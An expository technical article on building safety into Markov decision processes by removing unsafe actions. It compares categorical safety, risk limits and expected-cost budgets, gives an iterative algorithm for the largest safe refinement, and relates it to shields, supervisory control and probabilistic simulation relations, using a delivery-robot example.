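# Refinement relations between Markov decision processes as a way of building safety into an environment

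## Markov decision processes and three standards of safety

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent making a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. At each step the agent observes a state, picks an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state that depends partly on the action and partly on chance. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, usually starts from a model of this kind. This goal does not include safety unless a designer adds it. The designer can add a penalty for accidents to the reward, or constrain the policy, which is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. The designer can also build safety into the transitions by constructing a second MDP in which only safe actions exist, then letting the agent maximize reward there without further restrictions.

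According to the survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022), a penalised agent minimises its risk of violations only after training, and constrained optimisation offers no guarantee during training. Changing the transitions avoids this problem. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) wraps the original environment in a new one that has no unsafe actions. It does not change the agent or its training algorithm, so any theorems that held for the algorithm still hold.

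The new MDP is a refinement of the old one, in roughly the sense that a programmer refines a loose specification into a stricter one. The pieces of this idea come from reinforcement learning, program refinement, control theory and the theory of probabilistic systems, and "safe" does not always mean the same thing across these fields.

### States, actions and returns

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP as a finite set S of states with one initial state, a finite set A of actions, and a partial transition function P. The model also has a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

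P takes a state s and an action a and gives a probability distribution over next states. The distribution depends only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. P is a partial function, so it may lack a value for some inputs. Where P(s, a) has no value, the agent cannot take action a in state s. Deleting the entry P(s, a) therefore removes action a from state s and changes nothing else. *Categorical semantics of compositional reinforcement learning* (Bakirtzis, Savvas and Topcu, 2022) instead gives each state its own set of actions, which carries the same information. A(s) denotes the set of actions available in s.

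The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with positive probability. An action that succeeds 95 times in 100 and one that succeeds 9,999 times in 10,000 have the same support, because each can either succeed or fail.

A policy π takes the history so far and gives a distribution over the available actions. Many policies are simpler than that: a stationary policy looks only at the current state, and a deterministic one never randomises. The discounted return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ to the power t, so that later rewards count for less. The value of a policy from state s is its expected return,

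V(π, s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s,

and the optimal value V∗(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves from s. In an ordinary finite MDP with γ below 1, some stationary deterministic policy attains V∗ in every state at once. Neither memory nor coin-flipping helps. That stops being true once a constraint enters.

### A ledge and a corridor

A delivery robot begins in a state named Start, where the action "short" takes it to Ledge and "long" takes it to Corridor, both with reward 0. At Ledge, the robot can cross, which has reward 10 and fails with probability 0.05, or creep, which has reward 8 and fails with probability 0.01. At Corridor, it can walk for a reward of 6 or detour for a reward of 4, both without risk, or dash for a reward of 9 and fail with probability 0.1. Every action at Ledge or Corridor leads to Failure if it fails and to Goal otherwise.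 Goal and Failure are absorbing, which means the only action in either is to stay, with reward 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

P(Ledge, cross) gives probability 0.95 to Goal and 0.05 to Failure. P(Start, cross) is undefined because there is nothing to cross at Start. All the reward comes one step after Start, so each return is 0.9 times the reward of the last choice.

| Route from Start | Reward of last action | Probability of Failure | Return from Start |
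|---|---|---|---|
| short, then cross | 10 | 0.05 | 9 |
| short, then creep | 8 | 0.01 | 7.2 |
| long, then walk | 6 | 0 | 5.4 |
| long, then detour | 4 | 0 | 3.6 |
| long, then dash | 9 | 0.1 | 8.1 |

Working backwards gives V∗(Ledge) = 10 and V∗(Corridor) = 9, so V∗(Start) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot receives the reward for its action whether or not it then falls, and there is no reward to earn after Goal, so falling does not reduce its total reward. An agent that maximises reward alone therefore crosses the ledge, and one run in twenty ends in Failure. If the ledge were closed off, this agent would dash down the corridor instead and fail twice as often.

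### Categorical safety

A failure state is one that the safety requirement forbids the agent to enter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) calls for "categorical" avoidance of failure states, meaning that the agent must stay out of them forever with probability exactly 1.

In a finite MDP, whether this requirement is met depends only on which steps have positive probability, not on how large those probabilities are. Any run that fails does so after finitely many steps, so the probability of failure is zero exactly when no chain of positive-probability steps leads to a failure state. Even if an engineer improved the ledge until creeping failed once in a billion tries, categorical safety would still forbid it.

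For the robot, the standard rules out cross, creep and dash. It also rules out "short", which never leads to Failure by itself but leaves the robot at Ledge, where its only actions are cross and creep. The robot can still take "long" followed by walk or detour. The best safe value, meaning the highest expected return that any safe policy achieves, is therefore 5.4, which is 3.6 less than the 9 the robot could otherwise achieve.

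Whether this trade-off is sensible depends on what Failure stands for. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) give the example of a chemical plant that explodes when temperature or pressure passes some threshold. They find it inappropriate to count the explosion as a loss of yield when human lives are at stake. Penalizing it in the reward also leaves nobody knowing how large a risk the resulting policy runs. They think an agent generally cannot avoid error states altogether, so instead of categorical safety they ask for a way to control how often the agent enters them.

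### A risk limit

The risk of a policy is the probability that it ever reaches a failure state, and a risk limit caps this probability at a stated number above zero. The idea has several names. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) calls a policy (1 − δ)-safe if it stays in the safe set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list the finite-horizon version as a "joint chance constraint", one of seven common ways to state a safety requirement.

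Suppose the robot's limit is 0.02. The best deterministic policy is now to creep, with risk 0.01 and return 7.2. Creeping uses only half of the permitted risk, so a randomised policy can do better. If the robot at Ledge crosses with probability 0.25 and creeps otherwise, its risk is 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.02, and its return rises to 7.65. At a limit of 0.05 the robot may always cross, and the constraint no longer reduces its return.

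It would be odd to want a robot to choose at random how dangerously to behave. Geibel and Wysotzki restrict their learning algorithm to deterministic policies, partly to keep its behaviour predictable. In the example, this restriction reduces the return by 0.45.

A risk limit also applies to each run separately. If a robot's chance of failure is exactly at a limit of 0.02, it has about a 64 per cent chance of failing at least once in fifty independent runs. Whoever sets the limit therefore has to know how many runs it is meant to cover.

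### A budget on expected cost

Most work on safe reinforcement learning uses neither of these standards. When OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated training environments, in 2019, it saw no consensus on how to formalise safe exploration and judged constrained reinforcement learning the most sensible choice. This approach uses the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) describes as an MDP with an added cost function and a limit, typically on the expected cumulative cost from the initial state. The agent maximises expected return among the policies that stay within the limit. A designer can also track several kinds of harm by giving each its own cost function and limit, as Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) do in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

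Limiting expected cost is appealing partly because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so an algorithm can subtract a weighted cost from the reward and tune the weight until the expected cost is within budget. Optimal policies are also fairly simple. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that when a discounted problem with M constraints has any feasible policy, it has an optimal stationary policy that needs at most M more actions than a deterministic policy would. The robot that mixes crossing with creeping is an example, with one constraint and one extra action.

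To apply the standard to the robot, let a fall incur a single, undiscounted cost of 100, and let everything else cost nothing. The expected cost is then 5 for cross, 1 for creep, 10 for dash, and 0 for walk and detour. A budget of 5 lets the robot cross, and a budget of 2 gives the same answer as the risk limit of 0.02. Geibel and Wysotzki prove that if each failing run incurs a cost of 1 exactly once, the expected undiscounted cost equals the probability of failure. Here the cost is 100, so multiplying a risk limit by 100 gives the equivalent cost budget.

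If the designer discounts costs as well as rewards, the expected cost no longer matches the probability of failure, because later failures count for less. In Geibel and Wysotzki's scheme, the cost is incurred one step after the robot enters Failure, so crossing has a discounted risk of 0.81 × 0.05 = 0.0405. A limit of 0.045 would therefore allow crossing, although its true risk is 0.05.

Counting every visit to a failure state can instead overstate the risk. Wachi and colleagues show that the expected number of visits is never smaller than the probability of at least one, so capping expected visits also limits the risk, but it can be much stricter than necessary. If creeping fails, the robot enters Failure at step 2 and stays there, which makes nine visits by step 10. Creeping therefore has 0.09 expected visits but a risk of only 0.01. A cap of 0.05 on expected visits would reject it, although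 it easily satisfies a risk limit of 0.05. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a cumulative cost constraint that implies a probabilistic one, and notes that the two are not equivalent.

### Why a budget can permit rare catastrophes

A budget on expected cost limits only the product of how often harm occurs and how bad it is. With a budget of 5, the robot may incur a cost of 100 in one run out of twenty, or a cost of 5,000 in one run out of a thousand. A risk limit also lets some runs fail, but it caps the fraction that do.

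Suppose walking down the corridor scuffs the robot's wheels, at a cost of 5 each time. Walking then has the same expected cost as crossing the ledge, so the two are equally acceptable under the budget, and the robot crosses because crossing yields more reward. Every walking run would end with scuffed wheels, while 95 in 100 crossing runs end with no damage and the other five end in Failure.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates the effect with a very small MDP. Going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right ends the run. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every run ends with 5 units of damage. If only the expected damage must stay within 5, the best stationary policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. The average damage is still 5, but the damage now varies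 widely between runs. About a third of runs exceed 5 units, and about one in forty reaches 20 or more.

Trained agents show the same thing. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25 per run. They ran each trained policy 100 times and found that the ten runs with the highest costs averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, with mean costs between 47 and 87, so much of the excess reflects algorithms that failed to meet their constraint. Constrained policy optimisation provides clearer evidence. On one task its mean cost was 19, within the budget, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139. Its return was only 2.9, compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms, so the bad runs did not come with better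 performance.

Averaging can also hide differences in risk between branches of a policy. Gan and Mandal point out that the usual constraint applies only from the initial state, so a policy can satisfy it while behaving unacceptably after certain histories. If the robot has a budget of 0.5, equivalent to a risk limit of 0.005, and we again ignore the wheels, the best policy flips a fair coin at Start. The robot creeps along the ledge on heads and walks down the corridor on tails, for a return of 6.3. The expected cost from Start is exactly 0.5, but from Ledge, the only place where the robot can fall, it is 1, twice the budget.

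Setting the budget to zero removes the problem. If costs are never negative and every failure has a positive cost, an expected cost of zero means that the probability of failure is zero, which is why Oh and colleagues describe categorical safety as a limiting class of CMDPs. With any positive budget, however small, the robot's best policy still takes it onto the ledge in a few runs, but with a budget of zero it never goes there. The designer then no longer needs to track risk, because deleting "short" at Start and "dash" at Corridor is enough.

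## Refining a decision process by removing unsafe actions

Deleting "short" and "dash" lets a learning program try the delivery robot's remaining actions in any order, even at random, without putting the robot at risk.

A designer can find the two deletions by eye in an MDP with five states, but with millions of states the designer needs a procedure for finding which actions to delete, and some assurance that it deletes no more than safety requires.

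### What counts as a refinement

An MDP N is a refinement by restriction of an MDP M if it meets three conditions:

- Every state of N is also a state of M, and the two have the same initial state.
- Every action available in a state of N is also available in that state of M.
- Every action that N keeps has the same transition probabilities and the same reward as in M, and the discount factor is the same.

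If N keeps an action, it must also keep every state the action might lead to. A designer cannot keep "dash", delete Failure, and add its probability of 0.1 to Goal, because dashing can fail in the real corridor. Adding a handrail to the ledge may be a good idea, but it is not a refinement by restriction either, because it changes the probabilities instead of removing actions.

Refinement by restriction is a partial order. Every MDP refines itself, a refinement of a refinement also refines the original MDP, and two MDPs that refine each other are identical. Some pairs are not comparable. For example, if one designer deletes only "walk" from an MDP and another deletes only "detour", neither result refines the other.

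Any policy for N is also a policy for M that never uses the deleted actions. It produces the same runs with the same probabilities in both processes, so its risk and return are also the same. In formal verification, M is said to simulate N because M can match every transition in N.

"Refinement" has other meanings in work on MDPs. Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, start with a coarse model in which each state stands for a group of real states. They check a property on this model, and if they find a violation that the real system cannot produce, they split some of the groups and check again. Suppose an engineer deletes "short" and "dash", then merges Ledge and Corridor into one state, Midway, to save memory. Midway has the actions of both, so the coarse model contains a run in which the robot takes "long",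 crosses and falls. The real robot cannot do this because there is nothing to cross in the corridor, and splitting Midway in two removes the false alarm. This kind of refinement makes a description more detailed without changing the agent's options. Refinement can also mean turning an abstract policy, such as "go to the kitchen", into concrete motor commands, which is a separate problem.

### Subprocesses and puncturing

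Bakirtzis and colleagues reach almost the same definition using category theory, which studies objects through the structure-preserving maps between them. They define an MDP as a set S of states, a set A of actions, a function ψ that sends each action to the state it belongs to, and a function T that sends each action to a probability distribution over next states. Each state has its own actions, so staying at Goal and staying at Failure are different actions.

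Letting the available actions vary from state to state has practical uses. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Bakirtzis, Savvas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that must keep to a safe altitude. Its set of actions changes when it enters an area with a different altitude threshold.

A morphism from an MDP M₁ to an MDP M₂ is a pair of functions, f on states and g on actions, such that for every action a of M₁

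ψ₂(g(a)) = f(ψ₁(a)) and T₂(g(a)) = f∗T₁(a).

The equation on the left means that if a belongs to state s, then g(a) belongs to f(s). On the right, f∗T₁(a) is the distribution we get by drawing a next state from T₁(a) and applying f to it, so the equation means that the probabilities match. If the MDPs have rewards, a and g(a) must also have the same reward.

M₁ is a subprocess of M₂ if there is a morphism from M₁ to M₂ whose state map f and action map g are both injective. M₂ then contains an exact copy of M₁. A refinement by restriction is a subprocess that has the same initial state as M₂ and for which f and g map every state and action to itself.

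A full subprocess keeps every action that M₂ offers in its states, so an agent that enters one can never leave. Goal on its own is a full subprocess of the robot's MDP. Corridor and Goal together, with "walk" and "detour", form a subprocess that is not full, because the original MDP also offers "dash" at Corridor, and "dash" can lead out. The robot is safe there only while "dash" remains deleted.

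Bakirtzis and colleagues prove that, for any set X of states, there is one largest subprocess with exactly those states. It keeps every action that belongs to a state in X and can lead only to states in X. No subprocess on X can keep any other action, because a subprocess must contain every state its actions can lead to.

Puncturing removes a set O of unwanted states from a decision process, along with the actions that belong to those states and every action that leads into O with positive probability. The result is the largest subprocess on the remaining states.

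Puncturing the robot's MDP at Failure deletes cross, creep and dash. Corridor still has walk and detour, but Ledge has no actions left, which makes it a dead end (a non-failure state with no permitted actions). The action "short" is still available at Start because it leads to Ledge, not to Failure. In the punctured MDP, a run that takes "short" stops at Ledge. A physical robot there would still have to do something, and both of its possible actions may end in a fall.

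The categorical definition allows dead ends, which are states with no remaining actions, because it does not require every state to have an action and puncturing happens only once. In one example from Bakirtzis and colleagues, a robot visits three regions of a grid while avoiding obstacles, and it can also stay where it is. Staying put never hits an obstacle, so every remaining cell still has at least one action after one puncture. Dead ends appear when an agent has no such option, as with a vehicle that cannot stop immediately.

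*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) defines "dead end" differently, as a state from which every run ends in danger within a fixed number of steps. Ledge is not a dead end by that definition, because a robot that crosses from there usually reaches Goal.

### Repeating the removal

The remedy is to treat a dead end as if it were a failure state and puncture again. Let W be the set of states still in play, which at first contains every state except the failure states. Then:

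1. In each state of W, delete every action that has a positive probability of leading outside W.
2. Delete from W every state that now has no actions.
3. If step 2 deleted anything, return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

For the robot, the first round deletes the actions "cross", "creep" and "dash", and then the state Ledge. The second round deletes the action "short", which now leads outside W. Start still has the action "long", so the algorithm deletes no more states and stops.

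| State | Original actions | After one puncture | After repeated removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | short, long | short, long | long |
| Ledge | cross, creep | none | state gone |
| Corridor | walk, detour, dash | walk, detour | walk, detour |
| Goal | stay | stay | stay |
| Failure | stay | state gone | state gone |

*Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019) contains a similar cascade. It deletes actions that are certain to lead to the bad state, then deletes any state left with no actions and redirects moves into that state to the bad state. The aim is to maximize the probability of avoiding the bad state, so an action that only sometimes fails can remain, whereas categorical safety rules it out.

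Failure can become unavoidable many steps before it happens. Suppose a cart is rolling toward a wall. At each step it can lower its speed by one, keep it, or raise it by one, and it then rolls that many cells. It crashes if its new speed exceeds the number of free cells ahead. At speed 4 with five free cells, none of the three actions causes a crash on this step, so a single puncture deletes none of them. But the cart will still hit the wall. Even if it brakes as hard as it can, it rolls three cells and then two, which leaves it against the wall at speed 2, and on the next step it must roll at least one more cell.

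A cart at speed v needs v(v − 1)/2 free cells to stop safely, which is six cells at speed 4. The algorithm reaches the same answer without a formula for braking distance. It deletes the state with speed 2 and no free cells in the first round, the state with speed 3 and two free cells in the second, and the state with speed 4 and five free cells in the third.

The algorithm always stops in a finite MDP, because every round except the last deletes at least one state. To avoid rescanning the whole MDP in every round, the program can store, for each state, the number of actions it has left and a list of the actions that lead into it. When the program deletes a state, it also deletes the actions on that state's list and lowers the counts of the states they belong to. It deletes each action at most once, so the total work is proportional to the number of transitions with positive probability.

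### Why the result is the largest

If the initial state is still in W when the algorithm stops, the states in W and their remaining actions form a refinement by restriction, since every remaining action leads only to states in W. This refinement contains no failure states and every state in it has an action, so an agent can act forever without failing, whichever of the remaining actions it chooses.

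It is also the largest refinement with these properties. Let N be any other refinement by restriction that has no failure states and no dead ends. Before the first round, W contains every non-failure state, so it contains all of N's states. Suppose W still contains all of N's states at the start of some round. Every action in N leads only to states of N, which are all in W, so the algorithm keeps the action. Each state of N has at least one such action, so the algorithm keeps the state too. By induction, no round deletes a state or an action that belongs to N.

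This shows that the result contains every other safe refinement. It is also true that no policy can use a deleted action safely, even if it remembers what happened earlier. If the algorithm deletes a state in round i, every policy that reaches this state has a positive probability of failing within i steps. In round 1, this is because every action from the state might lead directly to failure. In a later round, every action might lead either to failure or to a state deleted in an earlier round, where the same reasoning applies. If p is the smallest positive transition probability in the MDP, the probability of failure is at least p to the power i. For Ledge, p is 0.01 and i is 1, so the risk is at least 0.01, which is exactly the risk of creeping. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (2023) uses the same kind of argument: from any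 state where an agent cannot be sure of avoiding the bad states, every strategy has a short path to one of them.

A policy is therefore categorically safe exactly when it has zero probability of taking a deleted action. Heck and colleagues state the same result for shields, which check each action an agent proposes and block or replace it if it is unsafe. When the permitted risk is zero, the classical shield makes every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that was already safe.

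One can also prove that a largest safe refinement exists without running the algorithm. Two safe refinements with no dead ends can be merged by allowing, in each state, every action that either one allows. Every action in the merged MDP still leads only to states in that MDP, none of which is a failure state, and every state still has an action. The merged MDP is therefore also safe, and merging all such refinements gives the largest one.

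This argument fails if the designer permits some risk. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015) describe an MDP with a risk limit of 0.3 in which the agent makes choices in two states. One combination of choices has a risk of 0.36, and every other combination is within the limit. Deleting either action in that combination makes the MDP safe, but merging the two resulting restrictions brings the unsafe combination back, so the designer has to choose between them. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) attach a penalty to each action that a restriction disallows and look for the restriction with the lowest total penalty. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

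### Invariant sets, games and supervisors

Engineers in several fields compute W under other names. In control theory, it is the largest controlled-invariant set that contains no failure states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes such a set as one where some choice of control inputs can keep the system inside indefinitely. For the cart, W consists of every combination of speed and distance that leaves room to brake.

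Position and speed are usually continuous in real machines, so a program cannot go through the states one at a time. The recovery-based method uses a flat-sided set of states around a stable resting point and a backup controller that keeps the system inside it. Staying inside this set is safe, but the set may be smaller than the largest safe one, so the agent may lose some safe actions. To restore some of them, the method also lets the system leave the set, provided the backup controller can return it within a fixed number of steps.

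Computer scientists often treat the same problem as a game. Since categorical safety depends only on which outcomes are possible, they can replace chance with an opponent who always picks the worst possible outcome. W is then the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure whatever the opponent does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) computes this region from a safety specification and an abstract model of the environment, and disables every action that may lead to an error. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), the most permissive winning strategy of such a game is unique, needs no memory, and can be computed in time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) uses this strategy to remove unsafe actions from the original MDP, which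 keeps the agent safe during and after learning.

Current software automates most of these steps. With the tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single command turns a small simulated world into a formal model. The tool computes a shield from the model and, at every step, gives the learning program a list with a true or false value for each action. This list is another form of the partial transition function, where "false" means that the action is undefined in the current state. In one test world, other characters can catch the agent. The permitted risk there is zero, and the calculation assumes the characters behave in the worst possible way for the agent. In another, the agent can slip into lava, and the permitted risks are 0.01 and 0.001. Shielded agents had only a few accidents in the lava world, while an agent without a shield kept having them throughout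 training, although it learned to earn a reasonable reward.

Supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham introduced in the 1980s, has a similar result for factories and other systems that move from event to event. A supervisor can prevent some events, such as a machine starting up, but not others, such as a machine breaking down, so it must prevent a start if a breakdown afterwards would violate the specification. The agent's actions in an MDP correspond to the events that the supervisor can prevent, and the random outcomes to those it cannot. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) restates the central result that the union of all the behaviours a supervisor can enforce within a specification is itself enforceable, and is therefore the largest such behaviour. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) proves that such unions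 are still enforceable when the supervisor can also force certain events to happen.

These results concern requirements to avoid something. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (2015) shows that most permissive strategies exist for safety requirements of this kind. A requirement to achieve something eventually may not have one. Suppose a robot must make a delivery at some point and can either wait or go. It can acceptably wait any finite number of times before going, but a restriction that leaves "wait" available also lets it wait forever. Deleting "wait" guarantees the delivery but rules out many acceptable policies.

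### Strengthening guards

In program development, refinement turns a loose specification into a finished program. The specification leaves some choices open, and the programmer settles them one at a time. In one notation, each alternative has a guard, a condition that must be true before the program may take that alternative. If several guards are true at once, the program may take any of the corresponding alternatives. Strengthening a guard makes it true in fewer states, which removes the alternative from the states where it no longer holds, just as deleting an entry of the transition function removes an action.

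*Programmatic Strategy Synthesis* (Batz, Biskup and colleagues, 2023) defines an order of this kind for programs that also use randomness. Program C′ implements program C if the two are identical except for their guards, each guard in C′ implies the matching guard in C, and, in every state, each choice in C′ still has at least one true guard.

A version of the game Nim illustrates this kind of refinement. Two players take turns removing one, two or three tokens from a table, and whoever takes the last token loses. One player moves at random. In the original program, the other player may always remove one, two or three tokens, since all three guards are "true". The strengthened guards depend on how many tokens remain. If some move leaves a number of tokens that is one more than a multiple of four, they allow only that move. Otherwise the choice makes no difference, and they allow all three.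 Any strategy that obeys these guards wins with probability at least 2/3, whatever the number of tokens at the start.

Programs can be compared by their results using a function f that assigns a number to every final state. The weakest pre-expectation of f gives, for each starting state, the expected value of f when the program ends. If the program leaves choices open, this expected value depends on which choices are made, so it has a minimum and a maximum. *Model exploration and analysis for quantitative safety refinement in probabilistic B* (Ndukwu and McIver, 2011) uses the minimum to define refinement. Program Q refines program P if, for every f and every starting state, the minimum for Q is at least as high as the minimum for P. The paper also treats such programs as MDPs, in which the open choices are the actions and the program's coin tosses are the random transitions.

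Removing alternatives can only raise the minimum and lower the maximum. Batz and colleagues prove this for their order, which gives

min(C) ≤ min(C′) ≤ max(C′) ≤ max(C)

whenever C′ implements C. For the robot, let f be 1 at Goal and 0 at Failure, so that its expected value is the probability of arriving safely. In the original MDP, this probability is 0.9 for the worst policy, which dashes down the corridor, and 1 for the best. In the largest safe refinement it is 1 for every policy. The discounted return also follows the pattern: it ranges from 3.6 to 9 in the original MDP, and from 3.6 to 5.4 in the refinement.

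A customer who orders a program does not know how the programmer will settle the choices the specification leaves open, so it makes sense to judge the specification by its worst case, which refinement never makes worse. An agent that maximises reward settles the open choices itself, so the best case matters instead. Refinement never improves the best case and often lowers it, although some of that loss may be necessary for safety.

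### Safety with nothing left to do

If refinement means raising the worst case, a program whose guards are all false refines every other program. In the rules that Batz and colleagues use to calculate the minimum, an alternative with a false guard has the value infinity, so it does not affect the minimum of the remaining alternatives. If every guard is false, only infinities are left, and the minimum is infinity for every f. Their rule for the maximum gives an unavailable alternative the value 0, so the same program has a best case of 0. The worst case exceeds the best case because the program has no runs, so neither value corresponds to a possible outcome. Batz and colleagues exclude such programs by requiring that at least one guard always holds.

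If a designer deletes every action from an MDP, the statement "no policy ever reaches Failure" is true, but only because there are no policies. In supervisory control, the empty set of behaviours likewise satisfies every specification. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* counts this set as one that a supervisor can enforce, so a largest solution always exists but may be empty.

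A safe refinement must therefore also have no dead ends. Junges and colleagues assume that every state of an MDP has at least one action, and Dräger and colleagues require a restriction to allow at least one action in every state. Since the initial state must also remain, the agent can always start and continue.

Removing unsafe actions does not ensure that the agent does anything useful. If the robot could also wait at Start, then an MDP in which it can only wait would be safe and free of dead ends, but the robot would never deliver a parcel. The largest safe refinement avoids this when a safe route to Goal exists. Here, it keeps "long" as well as "wait". If every route to Goal carried some risk, only "wait" would remain. A designer who wants deliveries as well as safety has to check separately that Goal is still reachable.

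### Combining several rules

Real systems usually have several things to avoid. Bakirtzis and colleagues consider two sets of obstacle states, O₁ and O₂, that have no states in common. Their Proposition 4 shows that puncturing an MDP at both sets together gives the intersection of the two MDPs obtained by puncturing the original at each set separately. This intersection has exactly the states and actions that both of those MDPs keep, so the order in which a designer removes the obstacles makes no difference.

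The proposition also includes a converse, that gluing the two separately punctured MDPs together along their common part gives back the original, but this needs an extra condition. Suppose some action leads to O₁ or O₂ with probability one half each. Puncturing at either set deletes this action, so gluing the punctured MDPs together cannot restore it. The converse holds if no action touches both sets, where an action touches a set if it belongs to one of the set's states or can lead to one. Safety depends only on the intersection, so designers can still use it to combine obstacles when the converse fails.

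Dead ends are a harder problem. Suppose one hospital department forbids the robot to walk down the corridor because the noise wakes patients, and another forbids the detour because it passes through a sterile area. The algorithm can apply these rules by deleting the forbidden actions before its first round. Under the noise rule alone, the robot can take "long" and then the detour, for a return of 3.6. Under the sterility rule alone, it can take "long" and then walk, for a return of 5.4. A department that checks only its own rule will therefore find that the robot can still do its job.

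When both rules apply, Corridor has no safe actions left. The algorithm deletes Corridor, then "long", and then Start. Only Goal remains, and the robot has no permitted way to reach it. Intersecting two safe refinements preserves safety, but it can create dead ends that neither refinement had.

A designer should therefore combine the rules before running the removal algorithm. Alternatively, the designer can compute the largest safe refinement for each rule, intersect them, and run the algorithm again on the intersection. Any refinement that satisfies both rules and has no dead ends lies inside both separate results, and so inside their intersection, and the second run does not delete it.

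Heck and colleagues combine shields in a way that never produces this conflict. They order shields by the policies each one allows, and the combination of two shields allows a choice only if both do. All their shields enforce the same safety requirement and allow the least risky actions in each state, so any two shields have at least one permitted action in common. The hospital's rules come from different requirements, so they may not share an acceptable action.

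To model collision avoidance among several moving agents, Bakirtzis and colleagues build an MDP whose states list the positions of all the agents, then puncture it by removing every state in which two agents share a position. With ten agents, 45 pairs must be kept apart. The deleted actions are combinations of moves, so the agents can no longer choose their moves independently. For example, if two robots stand on either side of an empty cell, either may enter it, but not both at once. If every robot can stay where it is, it is always safe for all of them to do so, and no dead ends arise however many robots there are. Aeroplanes cannot stop in mid-air, so checking each pair of aircraft separately may miss a conflict among three.

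If the algorithm deletes the initial state, then by the proof above, no policy can satisfy all the rules with certainty, no matter how much memory it uses. More training will not help, so the designer has to relax a rule or give the agent a new action.

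## Simulation relations between probabilistic models

Adding a handrail would make the robot's ledge safer to cross, so any upper limit on the risk of crossing without one should still hold, even though the change is not a refinement by restriction. Computer scientists justify such arguments with a simulation relation, which pairs the states of one model with states of another so that the second can match every move of the first.

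### Matching one step at a time

Let N and M be transition systems, which have states and named moves but no probabilities. Let R be a relation that pairs states of N with states of M. R is a simulation if, whenever it pairs s with t, for every move from s to a state s′, t has a move with the same name to some state t′ that R pairs with s′. M simulates N if such an R also pairs their initial states.

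Zhang, Hermanns and colleagues point out in *Flow Faster* that this allows "local" reasoning. A program only has to check single steps, but the conclusion covers whole runs, because each match ends in another pair from which the next step can start. M may also have moves that N lacks. For example, the full map of the robot's building simulates a map that shows only the corridor, but the corridor map does not simulate the full map because it has no match for "short".

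To make simulation useful for safety, a designer gives each state labels, such as "fallen" for a robot. Zhang and colleagues require paired states to have identical labels. Chadha and Viswanathan do the same, but they note that their results can be adapted to a looser rule, under which every label of a state in N must also be a label of its paired state in M. This rule can pair an intact robot in N with a fallen robot in M but not the reverse, so N may be safer than M but cannot be more dangerous.

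### Lifting a relation to distributions

An action in an MDP leads to a distribution over next states, so a relation between single states is not enough. *Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes* (Jonsson and Larsen, 1991) studies specifications whose transitions carry sets of allowed probabilities. One specification might allow crossing to fail with any probability up to 0.05, and another with any probability up to 0.02. Under one of the paper's criteria, the second specification refines the first because every process that meets the second also meets the first.

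Segala (1995), in *Modeling and Verification of Randomized Distributed Real-Time Systems*, borrows from Jonsson and Larsen a way to extend R from states to distributions, which he calls lifting. Let μ be a distribution over the states of N and ν a distribution over the states of M. A weight function w assigns each pair (s, t) a number between 0 and 1 such that:

- for each s, the weights w(s, t) add up to μ(s);
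- for each t, the weights w(s, t) add up to ν(t);
- w(s, t) is positive only if R pairs s with t.

The lifted relation pairs μ with ν if such a function exists. *Verification of General Markov Decision Processes by Approximate Similarity Relations* (Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate, 2017) describes lifting as a coupling, a joint distribution over two random outcomes that leaves the distribution of each one unchanged.

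Suppose two robots can only take "short" at Start. At Ledge, robot N can only creep and robot M can only cross. Let R pair every state with its own copy, and also pair Goal in N with Failure in M. The weights are then:

| | M reaches Goal | M reaches Failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| N reaches Goal | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| N reaches Failure | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |

The row totals are the probabilities for creeping, and the column totals are those for crossing. The two robots behave as if they used the same random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.95, both arrive. Between 0.95 and 0.99, only the crossing robot falls, and above 0.99 both fall.

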